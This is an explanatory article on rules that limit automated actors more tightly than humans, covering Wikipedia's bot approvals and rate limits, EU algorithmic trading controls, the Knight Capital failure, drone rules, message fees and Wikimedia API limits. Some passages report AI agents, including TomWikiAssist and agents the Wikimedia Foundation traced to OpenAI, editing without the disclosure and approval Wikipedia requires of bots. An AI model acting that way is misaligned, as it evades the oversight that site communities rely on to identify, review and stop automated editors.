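# Different operating limits for automated agents and humans in the same system

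## What a different limit for machines is

Many systems that people and machines share have tighter rules for the machines. Stock exchanges, Wikipedia, civil airspace and consumer lending all have such rules in some form. The rules limit how fast a machine may act or where it may go, or require it to get someone's permission first, and they often don't apply to a person who does the same job.

On Wikipedia, for example, anyone who notices "recieve" in an article can fix it without asking, but a program that finds and fixes every case by itself generally may not run. As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy lists spelling among the "context-sensitive" changes that unsupervised bots should leave to people, because nobody can foresee all the false positives. The misspelling may be in a quotation from an old letter, or it may be somebody's surname. An operator can get an exception by showing that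 no false positives will occur, or by getting the community's agreement to an unsupervised run. An editor can also use a tool that finds the misspellings, then accept or reject each correction. Wikipedians call this assisted editing and usually don't require approval for it, although other editors are more likely to treat it as a bot if the person clicks quickly.

Most of the evidence about rules like this one comes from four fields. In finance, trading firms let programs choose the timing, price and size of the orders they send to an exchange. MiFID II, the EU's 2014 law on securities trading, requires those firms to put limits on their programs. *High frequency and algorithmic trading obligations* (2014), a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, attributes this requirement to regulators' belief that such trading could distort a market badly and quickly.

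On Wikipedia, volunteers run bots that undo vandalism, archive old discussions and do other repetitive work. Other volunteers, in the Bot Approvals Group, decide which bots may run and on what terms.

Since 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has held drones under 55 pounds to their own flight rules, published as *Part 107* (2016) in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Rules for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight were still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

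Some lenders let software score applicants and refuse loans with no meaningful human involvement, which makes the refusal an automated decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as it took effect in 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated decisions that seriously affect them. This right does not apply when a loan officer turns down the same applicant.

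### Operating limits, automated actors and AI agents

An operating limit is a rule on how fast, how much, where or with whose approval an actor may act in a system it is already allowed to use. A cap on how many records a bank clerk may open in an hour is an operating limit, but a password that keeps strangers out of the bank's database is not, because it controls who may use the system at all.

An automated actor is software or a machine that chooses at least part of an action itself. EU trading law uses a similar definition. It includes programs that set the timing or price of an order with little or no human intervention, but excludes systems that only send a finished order to the exchange. So if a trader decides to sell 50,000 shares and lets a program choose when to sell them, the program is an automated actor.

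Drones fit this definition badly. Part 107 defines an unmanned aircraft as one in which nobody can intervene directly "from within or on the aircraft", so the rule applies even if a person on the ground steers it throughout the flight. Many drone flights therefore involve no automated actor. They still belong in the comparison because a pilot on the ground can't see everything a pilot in the air can, and a machine that flies itself may have the same limitation.

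An AI agent is an automated actor that uses a general AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, usually for a user. An ordinary Wikipedia bot does only the task its operator wrote down in advance, whereas nobody writes down an agent's steps. An account named TomWikiAssist, which began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, was an agent. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article about the case in the newsletter The Wikipedian, it ran on Anthropic's model Claude and on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without a person prompting each step. It created several new articles and edited others, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting.

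The volunteers who run Libera.Chat, a network of text chat rooms popular with open-source programmers, use the word "wander" for what sets agents apart. In the minutes of their *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), they reaffirmed that agent software that could in theory wander should stay off the network, and they cited earlier agents that had caused trouble for their operators.

### Limits on a kind of actor and limits on conduct

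A kind-based limit applies to an actor because it is automated, while a conduct-based limit applies to any actor, human or machine, whose behaviour crosses a threshold. You can tell them apart by keeping the behaviour the same and changing the actor. A small drone flying at 500 feet over open country breaks Part 107's 400-foot height limit, but a crewed helicopter beside it does not, so the limit is kind-based.

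Wikipedia's bot policy contains both kind-based and conduct-based limits. The approval requirement is kind-based, because administrators may block an unapproved bot even if all its edits were good. An editor called Headbomb compares approval to a driving licence, without which "you can get in trouble even if your driving skills are fine". The rule on "bot-like editing" is conduct-based. Editing fast is allowed, but if fast or large-scale edits go against consensus or contain mistakes an attentive person would have caught, they have to stop, whether they were made by a bot, a person using a script or a person typing.

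Some rules are hard to classify because they restrict one kind of participant but define that kind by its conduct. In 2014, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, offered two options for defining high-frequency trading. One was an absolute threshold on the number of messages a firm sends. The other covered any firm whose typical order lasted less time than the typical order on the exchange.

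Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline bars text generated by large language models from new and existing articles, though editors may still use a model's suggestions to polish their own prose (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The guideline appears conduct-based, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph breaks it just as an agent does. But an agent that runs on a language model has no other way to write, so the guideline effectively bans such an agent from writing articles.

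A kind-based limit also needs a definition of the kind of agent it covers. In *You Might Be a Robot*, the law professors Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that a right definition of "robot" or "AI" exists. They argue that California defined social media bots so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one, and they advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns" wherever possible. Their concern is serious for software, where people and programs can share the work in any proportion, but much less so for drones, because anyone can check whether a pilot is on board.

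### The forms a limit takes

Operating limits come in eight common forms. The two trading examples below follow the controls described in 2014, before the rules took effect.

| Form | Example | Where the rule stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate cap, or rate limit | A bot makes at most twenty edits a minute, unless its operator has explicit approval for more. | Wikipedia's bot policy |
| Size cap | A trading firm's systems block any order above a maximum value before it reaches the exchange. | Norton Rose Fulbright |
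| Ban on certain actions | A small drone may not carry hazardous material. | eCFR |
| Restricted place | A small drone stays out of controlled airspace around airports unless air traffic control has agreed beforehand. | eCFR |
| Duty to give way | A small drone yields to every other aircraft, whichever got there first. | eCFR |
| Approval before starting | An operator needs the Bot Approvals Group's consent for each new task. | Wikipedia's bot policy |
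| Required stop function | A trading firm can cancel all its open orders on all exchanges with a "kill button". | Norton Rose Fulbright |
| Required human decision | A person checks the list of affected articles before a bot adds sensitive categories to them. | Wikipedia's bot policy |

A stop function immediately halts an automated actor and cancels its pending actions. It doesn't restrict the machine while it works properly. A required human decision is worth having only if it involves human review, meaning that a person examines the machine's output and has both the authority and the information to change it. Someone who approves four hundred outputs an hour probably has neither the time nor the information to do this.

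The forms of limit differ a good deal in how much human time they take. Once a programmer has written a rate cap into the software, it needs no one's attention. Approval takes people's time once per task. A required human decision takes someone's time at every action and slows the machine to that person's speed, which may remove the reason for using a machine.

Part 107 also bars anyone from flying more than one drone at the same time, a limit that doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. It caps the number of machines per person without restricting how each machine behaves. This kind of limit is clearly relevant to software, which people can copy for almost nothing.

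### Disclosure and liability

An operating limit restricts what a machine may do, unlike a disclosure duty or a liability rule. A disclosure duty requires an automated actor, or its operator, to disclose that it is automated. Wikipedia's bots do this by having "Bot" in their account names. A liability rule determines who must pay for or repair the damage after something goes wrong.

TomWikiAssist ran into all three within about two weeks. Volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing as machine-made on 6 March 2026. A notice then appeared on the account's user page: "This account is operated by an AI agent." This disclosure came late and did not change the account's right to edit. Wikipedia already barred editors from generating new articles with AI, and an editor blocked the account.

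Responsibility was less clear, because the same notice contained a promise to take responsibility for the accuracy of whatever the account added, and nobody could enforce that against a program. Wikipedia's bot policy requires the human operator to repair any damage. The agent later posted a name for its operator, but The Wikipedian points out that an agent might invent one.

Although the duties are separate, a kind-based limit depends heavily on disclosure, because people can apply it only to machines they recognise. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation of agents that it traced to OpenAI. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without the disclosure and approval that the site requires of bots. The approval rule had been in place for years, but it did not stop undeclared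 agents from trying. The foundation asked AI companies, as a minimum, to run their systems so that website owners can easily identify them and choose how to deal with them.

Greig also reports that, a week earlier, senators from both parties had suggested making AI companies liable for the damage their agents do. Such a rule would leave agents free to act and give their makers a reason to be careful. It works best when a court can find someone at fault and order that person to stop. Lemley and Casey (2019) observe that courts back their orders to people and companies with penalties for contempt, and that ordering a robot to refrain from something will often be much harder. This is one argument for requiring a stop function in advance, so that a court's order to stop can be carried out.

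### Where machines have the looser rule

Machines sometimes get more freedom than people do. Reframetech, a German project on algorithms and the public good, points out that approved bots on Wikipedia may make more changes per minute than ordinary users, and that other editors check their work for vandalism less often. Wikipedia's software also hides approved bots' edits from the default list of recent changes. A bot therefore faces a stricter rule than a person before it starts, but a looser one afterwards. The operator appears to accept a trial in exchange for speed, so the approval rule alone makes Wikipedia look harder on bots than it is.

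The FAA's Part 107 rules make a similar trade for drones. They require drones to fly low and slowly and to stay out of everyone's way, and in exchange exempt them from the agency's usual aircraft certification procedures, except for some flights over people.

Other differences are accidental. A rule written without machines in mind can still limit them, though nobody has given a reason for the limit. Casey and Lemley noted in 2020 that US vehicle safety standards were written as if every driver were human, and warned that such wording could one day exclude machines that had become the best drivers on the road.

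### Three questions

A separate limit for automated agents can sound sensible but do little to reduce harm, or it can prevent some damage while delaying useful work such as removing vandalism. Judging whether it reduces harm requires evidence of what happened with and without the limit, and few rule-makers have collected any.

Wikipedia's policy holds bots to a high standard because they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do severe damage. If speed and scrutiny are the real concern, it is not obvious why the rule should single out bots, since a reckless person with a script can pose all the same problems and a slow bot under close watch poses hardly any of them.

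The traditional case for limiting bots may well apply to AI agents in large numbers. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's 2026 guideline, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a scale no human editor could reach. But this describes TomWikiAssist poorly, because the account edited at about the pace of a person. The Wikipedian judged that it caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. Some editors thought the rule on bot-like editing already covered it. Others replied that an agent can be a problem without being fast, and a cap of twenty edits a minute would never have restricted TomWikiAssist.

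## Speed and the harm done before anyone can intervene

One reason for limiting fast machines is that they can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops them. Once a fault has begun, the argument comes down to a product of three terms:

**expected loss = harmful actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until someone notices and stops them**

An attentive colleague can adequately protect a firm against a clerk's mistakes but offers almost no protection against a program that makes the same mistakes much faster. Suppose a clerk misreads an instruction and sends six bad orders a minute, each losing $100. If a colleague steps in after ten minutes, the firm has lost $6,000. A program that sends 6,000 bad orders a minute loses $6 million in the same time. To limit the loss to $6,000, someone would have to stop the program within 0.6 seconds, which isn't long enough to read an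 alert.

A rate cap lowers the number of harmful actions per minute, but it slows useful actions too. A size cap limits the loss from any one action, but not the combined loss from many small ones. A stop function shortens the time the harm continues, but only the part after somebody notices the fault. A cumulative cap limits the product of rate, size and time. Software adds up everything a program has done and halts it at a set total, so the loss has a ceiling however fast the program runs and however slowly people react.

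Loss per action depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. An editor can revert a bad change to a Wikipedia article in seconds, but a completed share trade is usually final.

The formula leaves out how often faults begin. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors. According to IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012), two thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, and every exchange, had experienced at least one errant algorithm. The sample was small and the question covered faults of any size, so the figures don't give a rate, but they suggest that faults were common.

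### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

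Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 its technicians installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, but they missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, orders that reached this server set off Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

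In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. In terms of the formula, the router made roughly 89,000 executions a minute for 45 minutes, at an average loss of $115 each, or about $10 million a minute. If someone had stopped it after five minutes, the loss at that rate would have been about $51 million.

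Assuming a constant loss per minute is crude, but the SEC gives no minute-by-minute figures. The loss came from unwanted holdings that Knight had to get rid of, and a larger holding usually sells at a worse price. If Knight's holdings grew steadily and the loss on each share grew in step with them, the total loss would rise with the square of the time. The first five minutes would then account for one eighty-first of it, or under $6 million. If instead the worst trades came in the first few minutes after the opening, stopping at five minutes would have saved less than $409 million. Knight's staff also made the rate of loss worse partway through.

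From about 8:01 that morning, well before trading began at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them, so they didn't help Knight stop the router sooner.

Senior staff at Knight quickly noticed large holdings building up in one account when the market opened. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the holdings came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

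So Knight spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault. A stop function would have allowed it to act before it understood the fault, provided someone had the authority to use it and knew when to do so. But a halt would also have held up legitimate orders, and the router alone carried about one percent of trading in listed US shares.

An automatic limit wouldn't have needed that decision. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. At the average rate its holdings grew that morning, the account would have reached $2 million in about a second.

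Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight's executions made up more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than ten percent. Some people who traded in those minutes got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. The $460 million therefore measures only the harm to Knight.

Since July 2011 the SEC had already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to keep controls that would block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders beyond a preset capital limit. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send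 bad orders.

### What the EU requires of algorithmic traders

A firm that checks its orders carefully may lose trades to one that doesn't. The Chicago Fed (2012) pointed out that checks before a trade can slow an order down, and that some brokers advertised how quickly customers' orders passed through their checks. Brokers may weaken the checks to gain speed. This is a good argument for a rule that applies to every firm, because a careful firm then loses less to its rivals.

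*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the technical detail of MiFID II for firms that trade by algorithm. The table compares its main controls with the formula and with Knight's fault. The last column is a judgement, since Knight was an American firm and its fault predated the regulation.

| Control | How it works | Term it reduces | Effect on a fault like Knight's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
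| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Loss per action | Partial. Knight had a price limit of 9.5 percent, but it didn't cover these orders. |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks an order for too much money or too many shares | Loss per action | Little, if the firm checks only child orders. The average execution was about 100 shares. |
| Message limit | Caps the orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends | Actions per minute | Probably large, if the firm sets the limit near its usual traffic |
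| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on | Total number of actions | Probably large |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds of unexpected activity | Minutes until someone notices | Helpful only if staff know what to do next |
| Stop function | Cancels any or all open orders on all exchanges at once | Minutes until the harm stops | Large, if someone uses it early |

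Besides having the stop function, a firm must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent. That duty would have mattered at Knight. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, so an abrupt halt isn't always enough.

Firms must also stress test their systems. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that a system has to cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades the firm handled in the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed a weakness at Knight, whose main risk-monitoring screen fell behind and showed inaccurate figures when volumes were high. It wouldn't have uncovered a forgotten function on one server.

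ESMA published the briefing in February 2026 after reviewing how firms in the EU used pre-trade controls. The review followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. The review found that most firms had adopted the controls, but that their practices often differed and weren't always robust. Under the regulation, each firm sets its own numerical limits, so two firms can comply with very different ones.

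The briefing, which is not binding, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't override it, even with someone else's consent. Changing the limit requires a review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. Splitting a blocked order into smaller pieces to get under the limit isn't allowed either. A soft block has a lower threshold and holds the order while warning the trader, who may then send it anyway, preferably after a deliberate step such as retyping the details. The regulation requires hard blocks, while ESMA only recommends soft ones.

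A soft block relies on human review, which works for a trader who places a few large orders an hour and has time to look at each warning. At Knight's 89,000 executions a minute, nobody could have reviewed the warnings one by one, although a sudden burst of them would itself have been a sign of trouble. Hard blocks don't depend on anyone's attention, so they matter more as speed increases.

ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check that the child orders don't add up to more than the parent. ESMA says this is meant to catch an algorithm that has gone into a loop. At Knight, this kind of check would have stopped each of the 212 orders soon after it was filled.

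Firms that trade without algorithms don't have to install these specific controls, but ESMA still expects them to guard against erroneous orders. This is because general EU rules require every investment firm to manage its risks, and people also make mistakes, such as typing an extra zero. The difference between the two groups is therefore smaller than the regulation alone suggests.

India has gone further by barring algorithms from placing market orders, which are instructions to trade immediately at whatever price is available. A limit order, by contrast, sets the worst price the trader will accept. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a guide that India's National Stock Exchange wrote for its member firms about algorithmic trading by retail investors, quotes the ban from an April 2025 circular. For commodities, the circular also bars algorithms from placing orders that must trade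 at once or be cancelled.

The ban on market orders reduces the loss per order. In a thinly traded stock, a market order can use up every reasonable offer and then fill at an absurd price, and a program may send another before anyone has seen the first. A limit order can't do this unless its limit is absurd. But a programmer can set a buying limit far above the current price, which makes the order behave much like a market order, so the ban needs a price collar too. The ban also doesn't limit the number of orders.

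### Charging for messages

Trading firms send exchanges far more messages than they make trades. Regulators and exchanges have sometimes tried to reduce this traffic by charging for it, and economists have measured the effects. On 1 April 2012 the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada, which oversees trading there, began to charge for every order, change and cancellation, having previously charged only for trades.

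*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compares trading in 248 companies on the Toronto exchange in March and April 2012. From March to April, the total number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30 percent, and bid-ask spreads rose by 9 percent.

The likely explanation is how market makers work. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the gap. When news arrives, it has to replace both offers before somebody trades against the old ones. If every replacement costs money, it updates less often, trades at outdated prices more often, and widens the gap to cover the losses. Quoting prices therefore normally involves a lot of messages. The fast market makers in Canada sent about 33 orders for every trade they made.

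The fee was tiny, at roughly $0.00022 a message in its first month. The 94 heaviest users each sent about 250,000 messages a day on average, which would cost about $55 a day. Malinova and colleagues think traders reacted so strongly because they couldn't work out beforehand what they would owe. The rate depended on how many messages everyone else sent, a total that nobody published. Some of the fall in traffic may therefore have been a response to uncertainty more than to the price.

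The 2013 study found that institutions paid wider spreads when they used market orders. Retail investors, meaning individuals who trade through a broker, did not pay significantly wider spreads, but their returns within the day fell, mainly on limit orders. The later version, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2016), *Taxing high frequency market making*, changed the finding on retail spreads. Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, report that the revised study found an increase of 0.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 90 cents on a $10,000 purchase. Both versions found some loss to retail investors, but neither found a large loss for any one person.

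Korajczyk and Murphy studied how the same fee affected large investors. Their sample contained about 1.2 million trades worth at least $100,000 each, many of them probably for mutual and pension funds. A fund that buys millions of dollars of one stock spreads the purchase over hours, and the price tends to rise as it buys. Fast traders can detect the pattern, raise their selling prices and buy alongside the fund, which raises the price of the rest of its purchase. The fee made it more expensive for fast traders to respond this way.

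They split the cost of a trade into a fixed part, which reflects the spread, and a part that grows with the size of the trade, called price impact. After the fee, the fixed part rose by 3.0 basis points and price impact fell by about 15 percent. In their baseline model, the change in cost for a trade of size S is

**change in basis points = 3.0 − 0.98 × ln(S ÷ $100,000)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a $500,000 trade, the cost went up by about 1.4 basis points, or $71. For a $10 million trade it went down by about 1.5 basis points, or $1,500. The two effects cancel out at about $2.1 million. Only the largest 7 percent of the trades were above that size, but they made up about 45 percent of the dollar volume.

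The fee therefore seems to have moved costs from big trades to small ones. Whether this was an improvement depends on whose costs matter more, and some retail investors own shares in the funds that gained. Institutions whose earlier trades had been most profitable gained the most, with a 28 percent fall in price impact. Both studies examine the same event in one country, and neither has a comparable market without the fee, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

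Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, studied a fee on high order-to-trade ratios that Oslo's stock exchange introduced in September 2012. The fee applied to traders who, over a month, sent more than 70 orders for each one that resulted in a trade. The exchange didn't count orders that stayed in place for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or size, so a market maker who left offers open long enough for others to use them was unlikely to be charged.

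Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks that had high ratios earlier in the year with stocks that didn't, before and after the fee. They found no significant change in spreads, volatility or the amount on offer at the best prices. They contrast this with Canada and with Italy, where a similar fee without Oslo's exemptions coincided with a 15 percent rise in spreads. They think the exemptions explain the difference.

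It's also possible that the Oslo fee didn't change much. The exchange-wide average ratio fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 17.3 in spring 2012, before the fee began, and then only to 16.7 in the autumn. The drop in high-ratio stocks compared with the others wasn't statistically significant. The best evidence of a reaction is that traders with ratios above 50 in a stock in May had cut them by an average of 36 percent by September. But over the same months, ratios that started below 50 rose by an average of 54 percent. Extreme values tend to move back towards the middle by chance, which could explain at least part of both changes. Oslo shows that an exchange can charge for extreme traffic without visible damage, but it's weaker evidence that the charge achieved anything.

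### Stopping faults or taxing ordinary trading

Message fees and pre-trade controls both restrict fast trading, but they affect different activity. A fee applies to everyday trading, and it can change behaviour only if someone weighs the cost of sending a message. Nobody at Knight decided to send millions of orders. At Canada's April 2012 rates, Knight's 4 million executions would have cost about $220,000 in trade fees, plus $220 per million messages. Knight was already losing about $10 million a minute, so fees of this size would not have stopped the trading.

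A hard block or an execution throttle causes only a small delay and an occasional false alarm on ordinary days, and it takes effect when something has gone wrong.

The evidence favours limits that stop malfunctions, but it's weaker than it looks. The costs of message fees have been measured in actual trading, whereas the benefits of pre-trade controls are mostly inferred by asking which control would have caught failures like Knight's. ESMA's briefing gives no estimate of the losses the EU's controls have prevented. It tells firms to count how often each control is triggered, which would help, although a blocked order isn't always a prevented loss. Knight's failure also shows that a firm can be subject to a sensible rule, believe it complies and still have no working limit where it needs one.

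A message limit can belong to either group, depending on how high a firm or regulator sets it. If the cap is several times higher than a firm's busiest normal minute, it will affect almost nothing except a runaway program. A cap close to normal traffic would make market makers ration their updates and probably widen spreads, as the Canadian fee did.

Canada's regulator wanted its fee to recover the cost of monitoring a growing number of messages, and Oslo's exchange justified its fee by arguing that excessive orders forced everyone else to pay for more computing capacity and bandwidth. Neither fee was mainly meant to prevent malfunctions, and these costs arise even when every program works as its owner intended.

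## Shared capacity and rate limits on bots

A harmless action can still use up something that other people need. Each request to a website uses some of its servers' capacity, and each proposed code change takes some of a reviewer's time. If a project's volunteers can check 100 submissions a day and 120 arrive each day, 600 will be waiting after 30 days, even if all of them are good. A bot that works correctly can therefore cause an overload, and stopping it means losing useful work, which isn't the case when a bot malfunctions.

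The Wikimedia Foundation ran short of network capacity when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. According to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), so many people watched a 90-minute video of Carter's 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that network traffic doubled, and a few of the foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour. The foundation can normally absorb such a surge, but programs that collect images for AI models had used up the spare capacity, though neither they nor the viewers had done anything wrong that evening. The bandwidth used for downloading multimedia grew by 50 percent between January 2024 and the spring of 2025.

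### Wikipedia's approvals and edit rates

Wikipedia's bot policy sets high standards for bots because they edit quickly, their edits receive little scrutiny, and they can cause damage. The first two reasons concern the attention of other editors. The approval process addresses all three before a bot starts work.

An operator posts a public request describing what the bot will do, when it will run and how fast. The operator has to show that the task is harmless and useful, that editors agree with it, and that the bot won't use resources unnecessarily. A member of the Bot Approvals Group then typically allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. Other editors can comment throughout. The group may skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task, especially if it trusts the operator. If a bot will have an administrator's powers, its operator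 must also be an administrator and show reviewers the code on request.

A trial can show that a bot works without showing whether people want the task done at full scale. R. Stuart Geiger describes an early example in a chapter of *Critical Point of View*, edited by Lovink and Tkacz (2011). In December 2006, a program called HagermanBot began adding missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. One member of the approvals group had approved it within about a day, and no other editor joined the discussion. Editors had long added missing signatures for each other now and then, but a growing number objected when a bot did it everywhere and at once. The eventual compromise let people opt out.

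Wikipedia's norm for bots is at most twenty edits a minute. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) describes an older, stricter rule that usually required ten seconds between edits, or five for bots that fight vandalism, which allowed six or twelve edits a minute. Under the current policy, a bot on trial, or one with no urgent task, should run slowly enough for people to review its edits. Bots without the "bot" flag should go slower than flagged ones, because their edits appear in the lists of changes that other editors watch. Operators can also make a bot slow down automatically when Wikipedia's databases are under heavy load, which lets it work faster at quiet times.

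Wikidata is a database of facts that Wikipedia's language editions share. A proposal on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, would cap each Wikidata account at 80 edits and 40 new pages a minute. Most of the problems it lists are technical, such as copies of the database falling behind and the query service missing updates. Another is that editors can't keep up with the changes or review them meaningfully.

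The proposed caps would help the servers much more than the editors. An editor who spends ten seconds on each change can check 360 an hour. One account making 80 edits a minute makes 4,800 an hour, enough to occupy 13 editors full time. Even at Wikipedia's figure of 20 edits a minute, one account would occupy more than three.

### The token bucket

The standard way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. A counter holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Each action uses one token, and an actor with no tokens left has to wait. In any period of t minutes, an actor can spend at most the tokens it had saved plus those that arrive:

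**most actions in t minutes = b + r × t**

If the rate r is 12 actions a minute and the burst limit b is 10, anyone can take at most 10 + 120 = 130 actions in ten minutes. Ten can come at once, and the rest must average one every five seconds.

A cap on the average alone would allow much bigger bursts. A limit of 120 actions in each ten-minute period has the same long-run rate, but a program can use all 120 in the first second. If the count resets every ten minutes, the program can send 120 just before the reset and 120 just after it. A server might handle 240 requests over twenty minutes but fail when they arrive within two seconds. Some allowance for bursts is still useful, since a person may open several pages at once and then read for a while.

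Burst size often matters most for servers, but the long-run rate matters more for human reviewers because submissions wait in a queue until someone reviews them. A rate limit that protects a server well can therefore still let through far more work than people can check.

Some systems combine a long-run cap with a short-run one. Wikimedia's limits differ between services, and one set in its *Rate limits* allows a logged-in program 100,000 requests an hour and 100 a second. At full speed, the program would use up its hourly allowance in under 17 minutes.

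The website pmwiki.org limits requests only when its server is busy. Requests from one internet address must then be at least 0.7 seconds apart, with no more than ten in 20 seconds. In *Too many requests*, a user called gnuzoo (2025) complained of reaching these limits too often. According to the reply, AI scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk, had been sending requests from thousands of addresses and sometimes made the site unresponsive.

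A person using one address is held to such a limit, but a scraper can spread its requests over many addresses. With n addresses, it can send up to n × (b + r × t) requests in time t. At pmwiki.org's rate of ten requests in 20 seconds, a thousand addresses could send 30,000 requests a minute. Accounts have the same problem if anyone can open a new one, so how well a rate limit works depends on how well the system can tell actors apart.

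### Higher limits for bots that identify themselves

In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation began to limit requests to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs fetch data or make edits. It aimed to reduce the share of requests from unidentified sources, then about 33 percent, according to its announcement, reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). The table gives early figures, which the foundation was still adjusting, from MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*.

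| Source of the requests | Limit per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Unidentified, apart from an internet address | 500 |
| A browser that isn't logged in | 1,000 |
| A logged-in bot | 10,000 |
| A bot with community approval | "Very high" |

A bot that logs in may make twenty times as many requests as one that doesn't, and an approved bot may make even more. Most Wikimedia projects also limit logged-out users, who are often people, to eight edits a minute, well below Wikipedia's norm for approved bots. These limits therefore restrict automation and also favor users who identify themselves.

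If the Wikimedia Foundation knows who runs a bot, it can contact that person or block only that bot; otherwise, it may have to restrict a whole group. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, point out that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot", and that measures against badly behaved bots can affect everyone who reuses Wikimedia's content.

Some of those affected are volunteers. A day after the foundation switched on the first limits, Piotr Gackowski reported that two editing tools had effectively stopped working. He had been making more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, an average of about 140 an hour. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the foundation, replied that it didn't want to break volunteers' tools but couldn't distinguish them from commercial scrapers. The tools would need to make their users log in, or run on the foundation's own cloud servers. This is a small change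 if someone still maintains the tool, but abandoned tools may never be fixed.

### How much trouble Wikipedia's bots cause

Bots can waste shared effort by undoing each other's work. Tsvetkova and colleagues studied reverts (edits that restore an earlier version of an article) in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people three times. They concluded that bots behaved as unpredictably and inefficiently as humans.

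The averages overstate how much bots disagreed, as Tsvetkova and colleagues partly acknowledged. Bots edited much more than people did, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Most of the apparent disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikidata took over those links in 2013, and the researchers believed that the conflict had ended.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that most reverts between bots were conflict. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions up to 2016. In articles, the median revert came 62 days after the original edit, a long delay if the bots were in conflict. In English articles, the other bot did not respond to 93 percent of the reverts.

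Much of this reverting was routine maintenance. In March 2013 a program called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days, about five a minute, because it was removing links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator had asked for permission in February, and the approvals group discussed and approved the task within two days.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that genuine conflict accounts for no more than 4 percent of the reverts between bots in articles, and probably about 0.5 percent. Reverts between bots made up 0.5 to 1 percent of bots' edits to articles, so the lower estimate implies roughly one conflicting edit in every 20,000 to 40,000.

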